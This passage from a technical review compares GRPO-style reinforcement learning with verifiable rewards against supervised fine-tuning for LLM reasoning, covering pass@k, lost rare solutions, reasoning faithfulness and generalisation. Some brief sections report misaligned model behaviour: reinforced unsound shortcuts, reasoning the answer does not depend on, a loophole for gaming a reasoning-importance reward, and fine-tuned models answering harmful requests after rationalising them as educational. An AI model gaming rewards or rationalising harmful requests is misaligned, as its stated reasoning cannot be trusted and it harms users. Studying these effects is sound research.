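*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects several other experiments that found gains in range. The ProRL team saw new reasoning patterns after a long training run, but also some loss in pass@k. They suspected that earlier runs had covered only one subject and stopped before the policy could explore much. Chen and colleagues measured a statistically significant improvement in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems. Shojaee and colleagues saw base models catch up on mathematics but found a different pattern on very complex puzzles.

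The programming result is important because guessing is unlikely to help there. A program that passes a full set of hidden tests is much harder to guess than a three-digit number.

Pass@k at large $k$ may also not measure ability at all. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 base models of different sizes on AIME. The 4-billion-parameter model outscored the 8-billion-parameter one from 32 attempts onwards and overtook the 14-billion-parameter one at around 200. If pass@200 measured reasoning ability, the smallest of the three would be the best reasoner. Xu and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that smaller models try more varied approaches. They therefore had a small model write the early responses when training a larger one. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model writing those responses, an 8-billion-parameter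 model scored 8.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than with standard GRPO.

Range is also a matter of degree. A language model gives every possible response some probability, and even random text would eventually include a correct solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts. A problem that a model solves once in a million attempts is out of reach in practice, so training that raises the rate to once in ten is useful even though the model could already produce the solution.

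These findings don't establish a limit for today's strongest systems. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had at most 32 billion parameters, and one of their programming models had trained for 832 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many turns might overcome the limits they found.

### New skills from old ones

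A model could also solve new problems by combining skills it already has. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the model knows how to do each one but chooses the right step only half the time. It then succeeds about once in a million attempts, too rarely to be of practical use. But it solves a three-step version one time in eight, which is often enough for GRPO to work well. If training on the short version raises the chance of choosing each step correctly to 99%, and the skill carries over to longer problems, the model will solve the 20-step version 82% of the time.

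Yuan and colleagues found some evidence for this in experiments where RLVR taught models to compose artificial string functions. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) cite these experiments in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* but say it is still unclear how far models can learn completely new skills.

Their own contribution is a theory of when outcome rewards teach a model to choose the right steps. It depends on the ratio

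$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{the model takes the step})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{the model doesn't take it})}$$

Training makes the step more likely if $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. In the multiplication example, $\rho$ for the opening "17 × 20 is 340" is 0.2 / 0.33 = 0.6, so that group's update discouraged a correct step.

Barzilai and colleagues prove that when every correct step has an advantage, training finds the full solution in a number of updates that grows with the square of the solution's length. Without that advantage, learning can take exponentially long or settle on a wrong combination of steps. This can happen even on simple problems if the base model is poor. The theory assumes that the model already has every separate skill and that training changes only when the model uses them.

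### How GRPO loses rare solutions

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, link the loss of range to the number of responses per question. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct response and $\tau$ the chance of one particular, rare kind of correct response. A group gives a training signal but leaves out the rare kind with probability

$$(1-\tau)^G-(p-\tau)^G-(1-p)^G$$

The first term is the chance that the rare solution doesn't appear. The other two remove the unanimous groups, which are either all correct without it or all wrong. When a mixed group leaves out the rare solution, the update makes the more common solutions more likely. Because probabilities add up to 1, this can make the rare solution less likely.

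The table shows this probability for $p$ = 30% and $\tau$ = 2%, next to the team's results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Group size | Chance of missing the rare solution | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 68% | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 79% | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 72% | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Groups of two do little damage because many are unanimous, and nearly half of groups of 32 include the rare solution. Groups of eight, a common choice, have the highest chance of missing it and the lowest pass@256. The close match is partly luck, because $p$ and $\tau$ differ between questions and change during training.

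F-GRPO reduces the weight of questions the policy mostly answers correctly. It multiplies the advantages in a group with $k$ correct responses out of $G$ by $(1-k/G)^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a group with one correct response out of eight keeps 94% of its weight and a group with seven keeps 35%. Like MaxRL, F-GRPO shifts training towards hard questions, and it requires no extra samples.

Plyusov and colleagues added this weighting to GRPO, DAPO and CISPO on three models, using groups of eight responses. Pass@256 on mathematics rose in all nine cases, by 3.9 points on average, and pass@1 never fell. For the Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO, pass@256 rose from 64.1 to 70.3. The base model had scored 70.5, so the weighting recovered nearly all of the loss from GRPO training. Training with a lower learning rate and without the weighting reached 69.2, which suggests that much of the recovery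 came from smaller updates.

The CISPO results suggest that training does not always narrow a model's range. Training on mathematics seems to have widened the same Qwen2.5 model's range in that subject but narrowed it elsewhere. In mathematics, its pass@256 was 73.2 with ordinary CISPO and 76.8 with the new weighting, both above the base model's. On science, logic and instruction-following, every trained version scored below the base model's 70.7.

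Missing rare solutions within a group can't fully explain why pass@k falls. Plyusov and colleagues also trained a model on mazes with only one accepted route each, so there were no rare alternatives to lose. Pass@k still fell early in training, because the model became less likely to find that route in some mazes. The new weighting also raised final pass@256 on these mazes, from 67–77%, depending on group size, to 76–97%.

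### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts a correct answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Wen and colleagues argue that this makes base models look better than they are. They propose CoT-pass@k (CoT for "chain of thought"), which counts a response only if both its reasoning and final answer are correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning and checked the judge's reliability by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO beat its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024. When they repeated the training, reasoning began to improve early, including on questions the model had not trained on.

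This conflicts with Yue and colleagues' hand checks, which found that base models often reasoned soundly on the hardest problems they solved. Neither check is conclusive, because the hand check covered only a few AIME problems and the automatic judge may have treated the two models differently. Base models often write short, untidy solutions, and the measure requires reasoning to be complete as well as correct, so a strict judge could reject their solutions for skipping steps. A lenient judge would approve some flawed solutions, and with 1,024 attempts, one wrongly approved response is enough to count a problem as solved.

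Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem about why answer rewards should improve reasoning. Let $q$ be the share of responses with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that such a response has the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that a response with faulty reasoning does. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group the average advantages are

$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{faulty reasoning: } \frac{-q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

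As long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, GRPO on average encourages correct reasoning and discourages faulty reasoning. In the multiplication example, only Response 1 is sound from start to finish. It has the right answer, as does one of the seven others, so $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 1/7. The formulas give +1.73 for correct reasoning and −0.25 for faulty reasoning.

The assumption that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ is reasonable for complete solutions, because correct and complete reasoning nearly always ends in the right answer. It is less safe for individual steps, because a weak model can be less likely to succeed after a correct step than after other steps, as Barzilai and colleagues' ratio shows.

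The theorem also covers only averages, so training can still encourage a particular kind of faulty reasoning. Suppose 10% of responses reason correctly and get the right answer 90% of the time, 20% use an unsound shortcut that always gives the right answer on the training questions, and the other 70% are right 5% of the time.

| Kind of response | Share | Correct answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
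| Correct reasoning | 10% | 90% | +1.23 |
| Unsound shortcut | 20% | 100% | +1.44 |
| Other faulty reasoning | 70% | 5% | −0.59 |

Here $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.26, so the theorem applies, and the average advantage for faulty reasoning is negative, at −0.14. But the shortcut gets the largest advantage. As it spreads and the other faulty responses disappear, $\beta$ rises towards 1 and eventually passes $\alpha$, after which training makes correct reasoning less likely.

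### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

Even correct reasoning may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. The model may have settled on the answer before it started writing. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer immediately. Let $p_t$ be the probability it gives to its original answer after the first $t$ tokens of reasoning, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

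$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_t,\,p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the model gives its answer a probability of 95% from the start, CIR is zero. If the probability is 5% for the first half of the reasoning and 95% for the second, CIR is 0.36 when measured in bits.

Their other measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning leads a reader to the answer. They delete the answer from the reasoning and ask GPT-4o-mini to infer it, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

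Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle, including ciphers, matrix operations and small sudokus. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model's answer on those tasks was practically fixed before it began to reason. In the most extreme case, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model filled the space for its reasoning on one logic puzzle with "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt.

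The likely reason is that these tasks didn't require written reasoning. The team also trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up below 0.15, this version did about as well as the model trained to reason, or slightly better. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason was 18 points more accurate on average.

Training brought larger gains on harder problems. On the most difficult MATH questions, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Across the puzzles, CIR and SR improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Outcome rewards therefore seem to produce reasoning that matters when the model needs it to find the answer. The models were small and had at most 1,024 tokens for reasoning, so the share of tasks on which reasoning became less important may differ for larger models.

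Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on a few solutions written by o3-mini before starting GRPO. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero, and trained the model on the reasoning but not the final answers.

| Solutions used for SFT | CIR after GRPO | SR after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
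| 64 | About 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without these examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Even two examples helped the reasoning, so the model may already have been able to solve these tasks but lacked a suitable way of writing about them.

The second remedy requires no written solutions. It adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer, with equal weight. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. The model could have raised SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the team also used a stricter version of the test that removes any paraphrase of the question, and the gains largely remained.

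Rewarding CIR has a similar loophole, which the stricter test doesn't close. A model could raise its CIR without reasoning any better by withholding information it needs for the answer until late in the reasoning. The extra rewards also didn't reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model's accuracy started near zero, since they contain no information about how to solve the problem.

### General strategies and brute force

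A model can reason well on its training tasks but stop reasoning that way when the tasks get harder. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) studied this with a puzzle that a model can solve in two recognisable ways. The model is given a function's code and one of its outputs, and has to find several inputs that produce that output.

Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 1302. A model can work backwards, which Pang and Wang call derivation. The input's first digit must be 1 or 6, the second 3 or 8, and so on. The model can also use enumeration, trying whole inputs until some work. A four-digit output has 10,000 candidate inputs, 16 of them correct. A ten-digit output has ten billion candidates, which makes enumeration impractical, but derivation takes only six more steps.

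Pang and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 18 functions. The model had to find two inputs for each output, which was four to six characters long. On new functions of the same difficulty, it reached about 90% accuracy and used derivation 85% of the time. They then made the tasks harder by asking for more solutions, lengthening the outputs, doing both, or using functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length.

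Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model only had to find more solutions. On the other three test sets, it used derivation less than half the time, and in most of its failures it kept enumerating until it reached the token limit. Accuracy fell to 6% on functions that change the length. The model had learned a general method and used it on familiar problems, so neither reward hacking nor a lack of ability explains the drop in accuracy.

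The remedy was to mix in an equal number of tasks with only one correct input. The share of derivation on the harder tests then nearly doubled, and accuracy rose substantially, even though the added tasks were not clearly harder than the original training tasks and were less like the harder tests, which ask for several solutions. This is probably because enumeration succeeds less often when only one input is correct. In the example above, a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries instead of once in 625. Derivation therefore has a larger advantage, and training reinforces it more strongly.

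Two further experiments support this explanation. Cutting the response limit from 8,000 to 5,000 tokens left less room for enumeration, and adding restrictions on the digits reduced the number of correct inputs. Both changes increased the use of derivation.

The model was most accurate when trained on an equal mix of tasks that asked for one solution and tasks that asked for several. With three one-solution tasks for every task that asked for several, it used derivation most often but was less accurate. It made more mistakes in its derivations and had less practice at finding several solutions.

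Pang and Wang also tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks without training them on any mathematics. The original model averaged 35.1%, the one trained only on tasks with several solutions 35.9%, and the one trained on the equal mix 39.8%. Three of the benchmarks are small contests, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the mixed model also did better than the other two on the larger Minerva and OlympiadBench sets. On MATH-500, where long, careful calculation matters more, the model trained only on tasks with several solutions was slightly ahead.

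## Comparison with supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning

SFT trains a model directly on written reasoning, whereas a reward for the final answer gives it no direct information about how to reason. Early comparisons concluded that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises, but later ones suggest that much of the difference depends on who wrote the training texts, how many there are, and how long the model trains on them.

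### What a model learns from a written text

SFT minimises the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

where $D$ is a dataset of questions and written responses. In the first section, the model gave the four tokens of "The answer is 408" probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.4. Their losses are 0.69, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.92, so training concentrates on the tokens that the model considered least likely.

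The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) update is the same as a policy gradient step with an advantage of 1 on every token, except that the text comes from a dataset rather than the policy. SFT can therefore teach steps that the policy would almost never sample. If a policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, practically every GRPO group for that problem contains only failures, so all the advantages are zero. A written rationale of 500 tokens still provides 500 targets for that problem, while a group of eight checked responses provides only eight yes-or-no results.

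GRPO can learn from failures, though, such as the six wrong responses to "What is 17 × 24?", which ordinary SFT cannot use. SFT also trains the model only to continue well-written text. When the model later makes a mistake, it has to continue from that mistake, and clean rationales contain few examples of how to recover. GRPO trains on the policy's own text, including its mistakes.

### Where rationales come from and what they cost

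Human experts wrote the rationales in early datasets, and *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (2024) says this severely limited how many there were. A stronger model can write them instead. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) had GPT-3.5 write 20,000 rationales for each of 18 datasets and kept only those that led to correct answers. People taking ten minutes per rationale would have needed 60,000 hours to write all 360,000. Training a smaller model on a stronger model's responses is a form of distillation. More recent examples include OpenThoughts and Phi-4-reasoning, which *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes as relying on long reasoning from a teacher model.

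The model can also write its own training texts, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model only on its correct responses. This requires an answer key, as GRPO does, but no teacher.

The two methods overlap in practice, because the written reasoning used for SFT is now often a product of reinforcement learning. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek first trained expert models for areas such as mathematics and programming, using SFT and then reinforcement learning. It then used rejection sampling to collect good responses from these experts as SFT data for the final model. It didn't directly reuse responses from an internal version of R1, which were accurate but too long and badly formatted.

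A rationale takes a lot of work to write but can train any number of models. GRPO's responses each take little compute to generate, but the policy has to produce new ones throughout training, and reusing them to train another model causes the same problems as using outdated samples. However, a checker can score attempts at problems that no available teacher can solve, as long as someone knows the answer or can test it.

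Which method takes less compute depends on the setup. In one comparison described below, GRPO took 27 GPU-hours on questions of mixed difficulty, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning took 7, plus 22 for trying other settings. On easy questions, GRPO took 15.5 hours and fine-tuning took 21.3, because so many correct responses passed the filter that fine-tuning had more data to train on. The fine-tuning figures exclude the time spent sampling responses.

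### When the rules change

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which can read text and images, on two tasks and then tested it on the same tasks with different rules.

In the first task, a card game, the model combines four cards into an expression that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt gives these values. In the second task, the model follows directions through city streets. It learns to choose compass directions such as "northeast", and the test requires relative ones such as "slightly left". Other tests keep the rules but change the images, from black suits to red ones and from New York streets to those of other cities.

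Both methods started from the same model, which had already been through some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. The table gives success rates in percent, except for the rule-change tests for navigation, where it gives the accuracy of single steps.

| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
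| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. One score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, a drop so large that the model was probably still answering with compass directions, which the test no longer accepted. That would be a failure to follow the new rule and wouldn't mean the model had lost its understanding of space.

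The reinforcement learning in these experiments used PPO, and after a wrong answer the checker returned a message and the model could try again. On the text card game with the new rule, training improved the score by 6.0 points when the model was allowed ten attempts and by 0.5 when it was allowed one, with the same amount of computation. A standard GRPO run, which gives no feedback and allows no second attempt, might therefore have shown much less transfer.

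Chu and colleagues also found limits to reinforcement learning. Without any SFT, every run on the card game failed because the model's responses were rambling and the checker couldn't find an answer to score. Reinforcement learning also couldn't restore performance under the new rule when it started from a model that had been through too much SFT.

*Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning consistently outperformed SFT in translating legal texts. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained two models to find the best explanation for a set of observations. SFT on synthetic rationales lowered the average score on 11 unseen tasks by 0.4 points for both models. GRPO on the same pool of training tasks, rewarding only correct answers, raised it by 5.9 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 3.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model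 distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Those averages depend heavily on one test, a set of murder mysteries, where GRPO raised accuracy by 21 and 30 points. Without that test, the average gains would be 4.4 and 1.1 points. GRPO still did better than SFT, but the evidence of broad transfer is weak for the distilled model.

### Longer training on better rationales

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that earlier studies often stopped SFT too soon or used poor data. They trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long rationales written by Qwen3-32B, all ending in correct answers. Consistent with the earlier findings, after one pass through the data a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had improved a lot at mathematics but little at programming or science, and had become worse at following instructions.

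They then continued for eight passes. Scores outside mathematics typically fell at first, then recovered and rose above the base model's. Early in training, the model's responses grew very long and kept returning to unproductive ideas. Later they became shorter and more accurate.

The next table compares three schedules with 640 updates each. The two schedules in the middle rows also used the same amount of data per update, so they differ only in whether the model saw many examples once or fewer examples repeatedly.

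| Examples | Passes | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |

Repetition helped even on tests of programming and science, so the model was not simply memorising the solutions. The model did overfit when Ren and colleagues combined 16 passes over the data with a high learning rate that never declined.

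The quality of the rationales mattered at least as much. Fine-tuning on lower-quality solutions from a public collection lowered the model's programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. After fine-tuning on long rationales for a simple arithmetic game, the same model improved from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond, although the game involves no science or advanced mathematics. It may have learned habits useful in many subjects, such as checking a result and backtracking after a mistake. Weaker models gained less from the same rationales and tended to copy their length.

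These experiments compared SFT with the base model, not with reinforcement learning. They show that SFT on rationales can generalise, but not that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning does.

### Matching the number of responses

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO and SFT directly in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because GRPO trains on several responses to each question, while SFT often trains on only one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 17,000 mathematics questions from DAPO's dataset and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics. The base model averaged 33.8%, and GRPO with eight responses per question raised the average to 43.8%.

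The responses for SFT came from either Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or the model that had just been trained with GRPO. The first experiments used one correct response per question, and later ones used about 138,000 responses in total, nearly as many as GRPO had used.

| Source of the SFT data | One per question | As many as GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% GRPO-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
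| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With enough responses from the GRPO-trained model, SFT generalised as well as GRPO. The mixture did slightly better, but each result comes from a single training run, so its 0.6-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference. Results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 42.5% with GRPO and 42.6% with the best mixture.

This result is weaker evidence that SFT can replace GRPO than it first appears, because the successful training data came from a model that GRPO had already trained. When all the data came from another, stronger model, SFT remained 7 points behind with the same number of responses. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through GRPO, which is useful, but someone still has to run GRPO first.

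Of the 138,264 responses, 98,641 were wrong. SFT made these wrong responses more likely, yet adding them to the training data improved results outside mathematics. Hou and colleagues suggest that many contain correct steps before the final error. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites another study in which training on incorrect reasoning improved generalisation.

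The number of different responses also mattered more than the amount of computation. Three passes over the 39,623 correct responses took nearly as much computation as one pass over the full set, but led to a lower average. This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition helps. However, their rationales were long texts written by a different model, which may take several passes to learn from, whereas responses from a GRPO-trained version of the same model are already close to what it would write.

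Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. A language model sorted the methods in the responses into 138 kinds, and larger datasets contained more examples of the rare ones. A model trained on responses that used only common methods solved 40 MMLU-Pro benchmark questions with a rare method, compared with 108 after ordinary training.

Part of the gap between SFT and GRPO probably came from how the models presented their answers. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing gives about 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, and SFT on one Qwen3-14B response per question lowered this to 1.1%. A model that scores far below guessing is most likely giving answers in a form that can't be scored. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of the gap between this SFT model and the GRPO-trained one.

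### GRPO against rejection sampling

Giving both methods responses from the same starting model isolates the effect of GRPO more cleanly. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, did this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on artificial counting problems. One problem is to take the numbers from 3 to 51, keep those that are even and divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each result and find the median.

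The main set had 100 questions, about a third each easy, medium and hard, judged by how often the base model solved them. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the base model wrote 192 responses to each question, 19,200 in all, and was trained on the correct ones for several passes. GRPO used the same number of responses but sampled them from the current policy over 300 steps. Chaudhry tried nine fine-tuning settings on each set of questions but only one GRPO recipe, so better tuning can't explain any lead for GRPO.

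Another set contained only easy questions, and a further set contained only the 73 questions from the mixed set that the base model solved one to seven times in eight attempts. The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems with greedy decoding and with random sampling, and pass@64 on 100 of them.

| Training | Greedy | Sampled | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 42.5 | 98.0 |
| Rejection sampling, easy | 65.9 | 53.5 | 94.0 |
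| Rejection sampling, mixed | 69.6 | 54.4 | 96.3 |
| Rejection sampling, selected | 66.9 | 51.2 | 95.3 |
| Rejection sampling in three rounds, selected | 70.1 | 58.5 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3 | 70.1 | 95.7 |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8 | 77.1 | 96.3 |
| GRPO, selected | 77.8 | 76.3 | 96.7 |
| GRPO with a reward for format only | 63.7 | 60.3 | 94.0 |
| GRPO with a random reward | 47.7 | 33.6 | 91.0 |

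With greedy decoding, GRPO scored 9.2 points higher than rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the mixed questions. Chaudhry added this comparison after seeing the test results. In the planned comparison, on the selected questions, GRPO led by 10.9 points, but it also sampled more responses (19,200 against 14,016). The main results are averages over three runs, while the two control rewards had one run each.

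Most of GRPO's improvement came on hard questions. The base model solved 29% of them, the models trained by single-round rejection sampling solved 23% to 30%, and the model trained with GRPO on mixed questions solved 58%. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses in the mixed fine-tuning set answered hard questions. Pooling all correct responses gives more weight to questions the model already solves more often. Averaging within each question would instead give the log p objective described earlier, which favours hard questions.

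Rejection-sampling fine-tuning improved sampled accuracy by about ten points. The format-only reward improved it by 18 points without rewarding correctness, so fine-tuning may have helped mostly by improving formatting. The random reward made the model much worse, unlike the random rewards that raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores.

None of the methods raised pass@64. The base model could already solve 98 of the 100 problems within 64 attempts, which left little room to show that a method helped it solve new problems. GRPO made the model far more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

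GRPO learns nothing from groups of responses that all receive the same score, so its advantage might come simply from selecting useful questions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues this for models that read images, and finds that SFT on questions filtered by difficulty could outperform GRPO on unfamiliar tests. Here, selecting such questions did not close the gap between rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO. It lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 2.7 points, but that is close to the variation from running the same test on different machines, so it isn't clear that filtering hurt.

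Sampling new responses after each round of fine-tuning, as the three-round version did, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The rest could come from learning from failures, from refreshing the samples 300 times instead of three, or from GRPO's higher learning rate, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

Training with GRPO also led to longer responses. In the mixed condition, 8.7% of GRPO's test responses hit the length limit, compared with 2.0% for rejection sampling. GRPO's lead would still be 7.2 points if all of the cut-off fine-tuning responses had been correct. On a harder set of problems with larger ranges and more steps, nearly half of GRPO's responses were cut off, so those results are hard to interpret.

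### Why the results differ

Hou and colleagues found that SFT could match GRPO, but Chaudhry found that it couldn't. The most important difference between their experiments is the source of the responses used for SFT, because responses from a GRPO-trained model contain improvements that a base model's responses lack. The experiments also differed in the number of questions, about 17,000 in one and 100 in the other, and Chaudhry trained only on correct responses.

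The two studies also measured different things, with Hou and colleagues looking mainly at transfer from mathematics to other subjects and Chaudhry at new problems of the same kind. Their results are compatible because SFT can reproduce a skill from good enough examples, but filtering the base model's responses once doesn't necessarily produce such examples.

More frequent sampling may narrow the gap further. Chaudhry discusses two studies in which filtered fine-tuning came close to GRPO. Both sampled new responses from the current policy in every iteration, and one used about 860,000 problems. In DeepSeek's early test, fresh responses also narrowed GRPO's lead but didn't eliminate it. The evidence against rejection sampling is therefore strongest when responses are sampled only once, especially with few questions. Chaudhry's own results come from one artificial task and one 4-billion-parameter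 model, and the training updated only a small set of added parameters.

### When examples leave little for GRPO

Good demonstrations can also be far more effective than a reward. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used a program to generate problems about failed GPU training runs. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had to identify the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A checker gave partial credit for each part. SFT used 1,200 perfect answers from the same program.

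| Training | Hard problems | Unfamiliar variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the score by about 50 points out of 100. Adding GRPO afterwards brought no detectable gain on the hard problems and a gain of 0.33 points on a set of unfamiliar variants (excluding some easier types of problem). The model could still have gained up to 17 points on the hard problems, so it hadn't run out of room to improve.

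A likely explanation is that the remaining errors were too consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard problems that the model hadn't fully solved, three samples all got the same score. In many groups, all or nearly all responses would therefore have received the same score, even with partial credit. If the model makes the same mistake every time, GRPO has no better response to reinforce, but a demonstration of the right answer can fix the mistake directly.

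The GRPO run used only 60 steps and a low learning rate, and the whole study cost $8.69 in computing, so longer training could change the result. The demonstrations were structured answers without written reasoning. They taught the model exactly what the checker tested for, which may have been most of the difficulty. Sagtani and Garg sensibly advise comparing a model after SFT and GRPO with the same model after SFT alone, because a comparison with the base model would have made GRPO appear responsible for a gain of more than 50 points.

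Distillation can teach a small model reasoning strategies that a large model found during its own training and that the small model may never discover itself. DeepSeek found that training a smaller model on R1's responses worked better than applying reinforcement learning to the smaller model directly. However, distillation requires a large model that has already been trained, and there is little reason to expect imitation alone to make the small model better than the large one.

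A newer method, on-policy distillation, combines features of SFT and reinforcement learning. The smaller model writes the responses, and a stronger model supplies a training signal for each token. According to Hou and colleagues, this causes less forgetting than ordinary SFT and needs fewer samples and less computation than reinforcement learning.

### Forgetting

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others. In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue that online reinforcement learning causes less of this forgetting than SFT because the model trains on its own responses.

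A calculation shows why this could help. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time. The policy closest to the original that always answers correctly keeps the correct responses in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its KL divergence from the original is $\log(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$. If SFT teaches the model to always write one solution that originally had a probability of 1%, the divergence is $\log(1/0.01) \approx 4.6$. The second model has moved much further to reach the same accuracy, so its other abilities are more likely to change.

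The calculation supports training on the model's own responses, whether with GRPO or rejection sampling. In Chaudhry's experiment, accuracy on GSM8K, which was not part of the training, rose from 88.0% to between 90.9% and 91.9% after single-round rejection sampling and to about 93% after GRPO. The format-only reward gave 93.2%, so the benefit probably came from clearer answers rather than better arithmetic.

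SFT on another model's text doesn't always cause forgetting either. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 68.9% on IFEval, an instruction-following test, after eight passes over good rationales, compared with 64.2% for the base model. With the lower-quality solutions, it scored 52.8%.

Safety was an exception, because models trained on long rationales became more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request was for educational purposes. The effect was much smaller when the training examples contained only the final solution, so the learned reasoning habits seem to be responsible.

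### SFT followed by reinforcement learning

Most strong reasoning models were trained with both methods. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, studied what each contributes. They sampled 256 responses per problem from published models, grouped responses with similar wording, and counted the groups of correct and incorrect ones. The table shows the average number of groups per problem.

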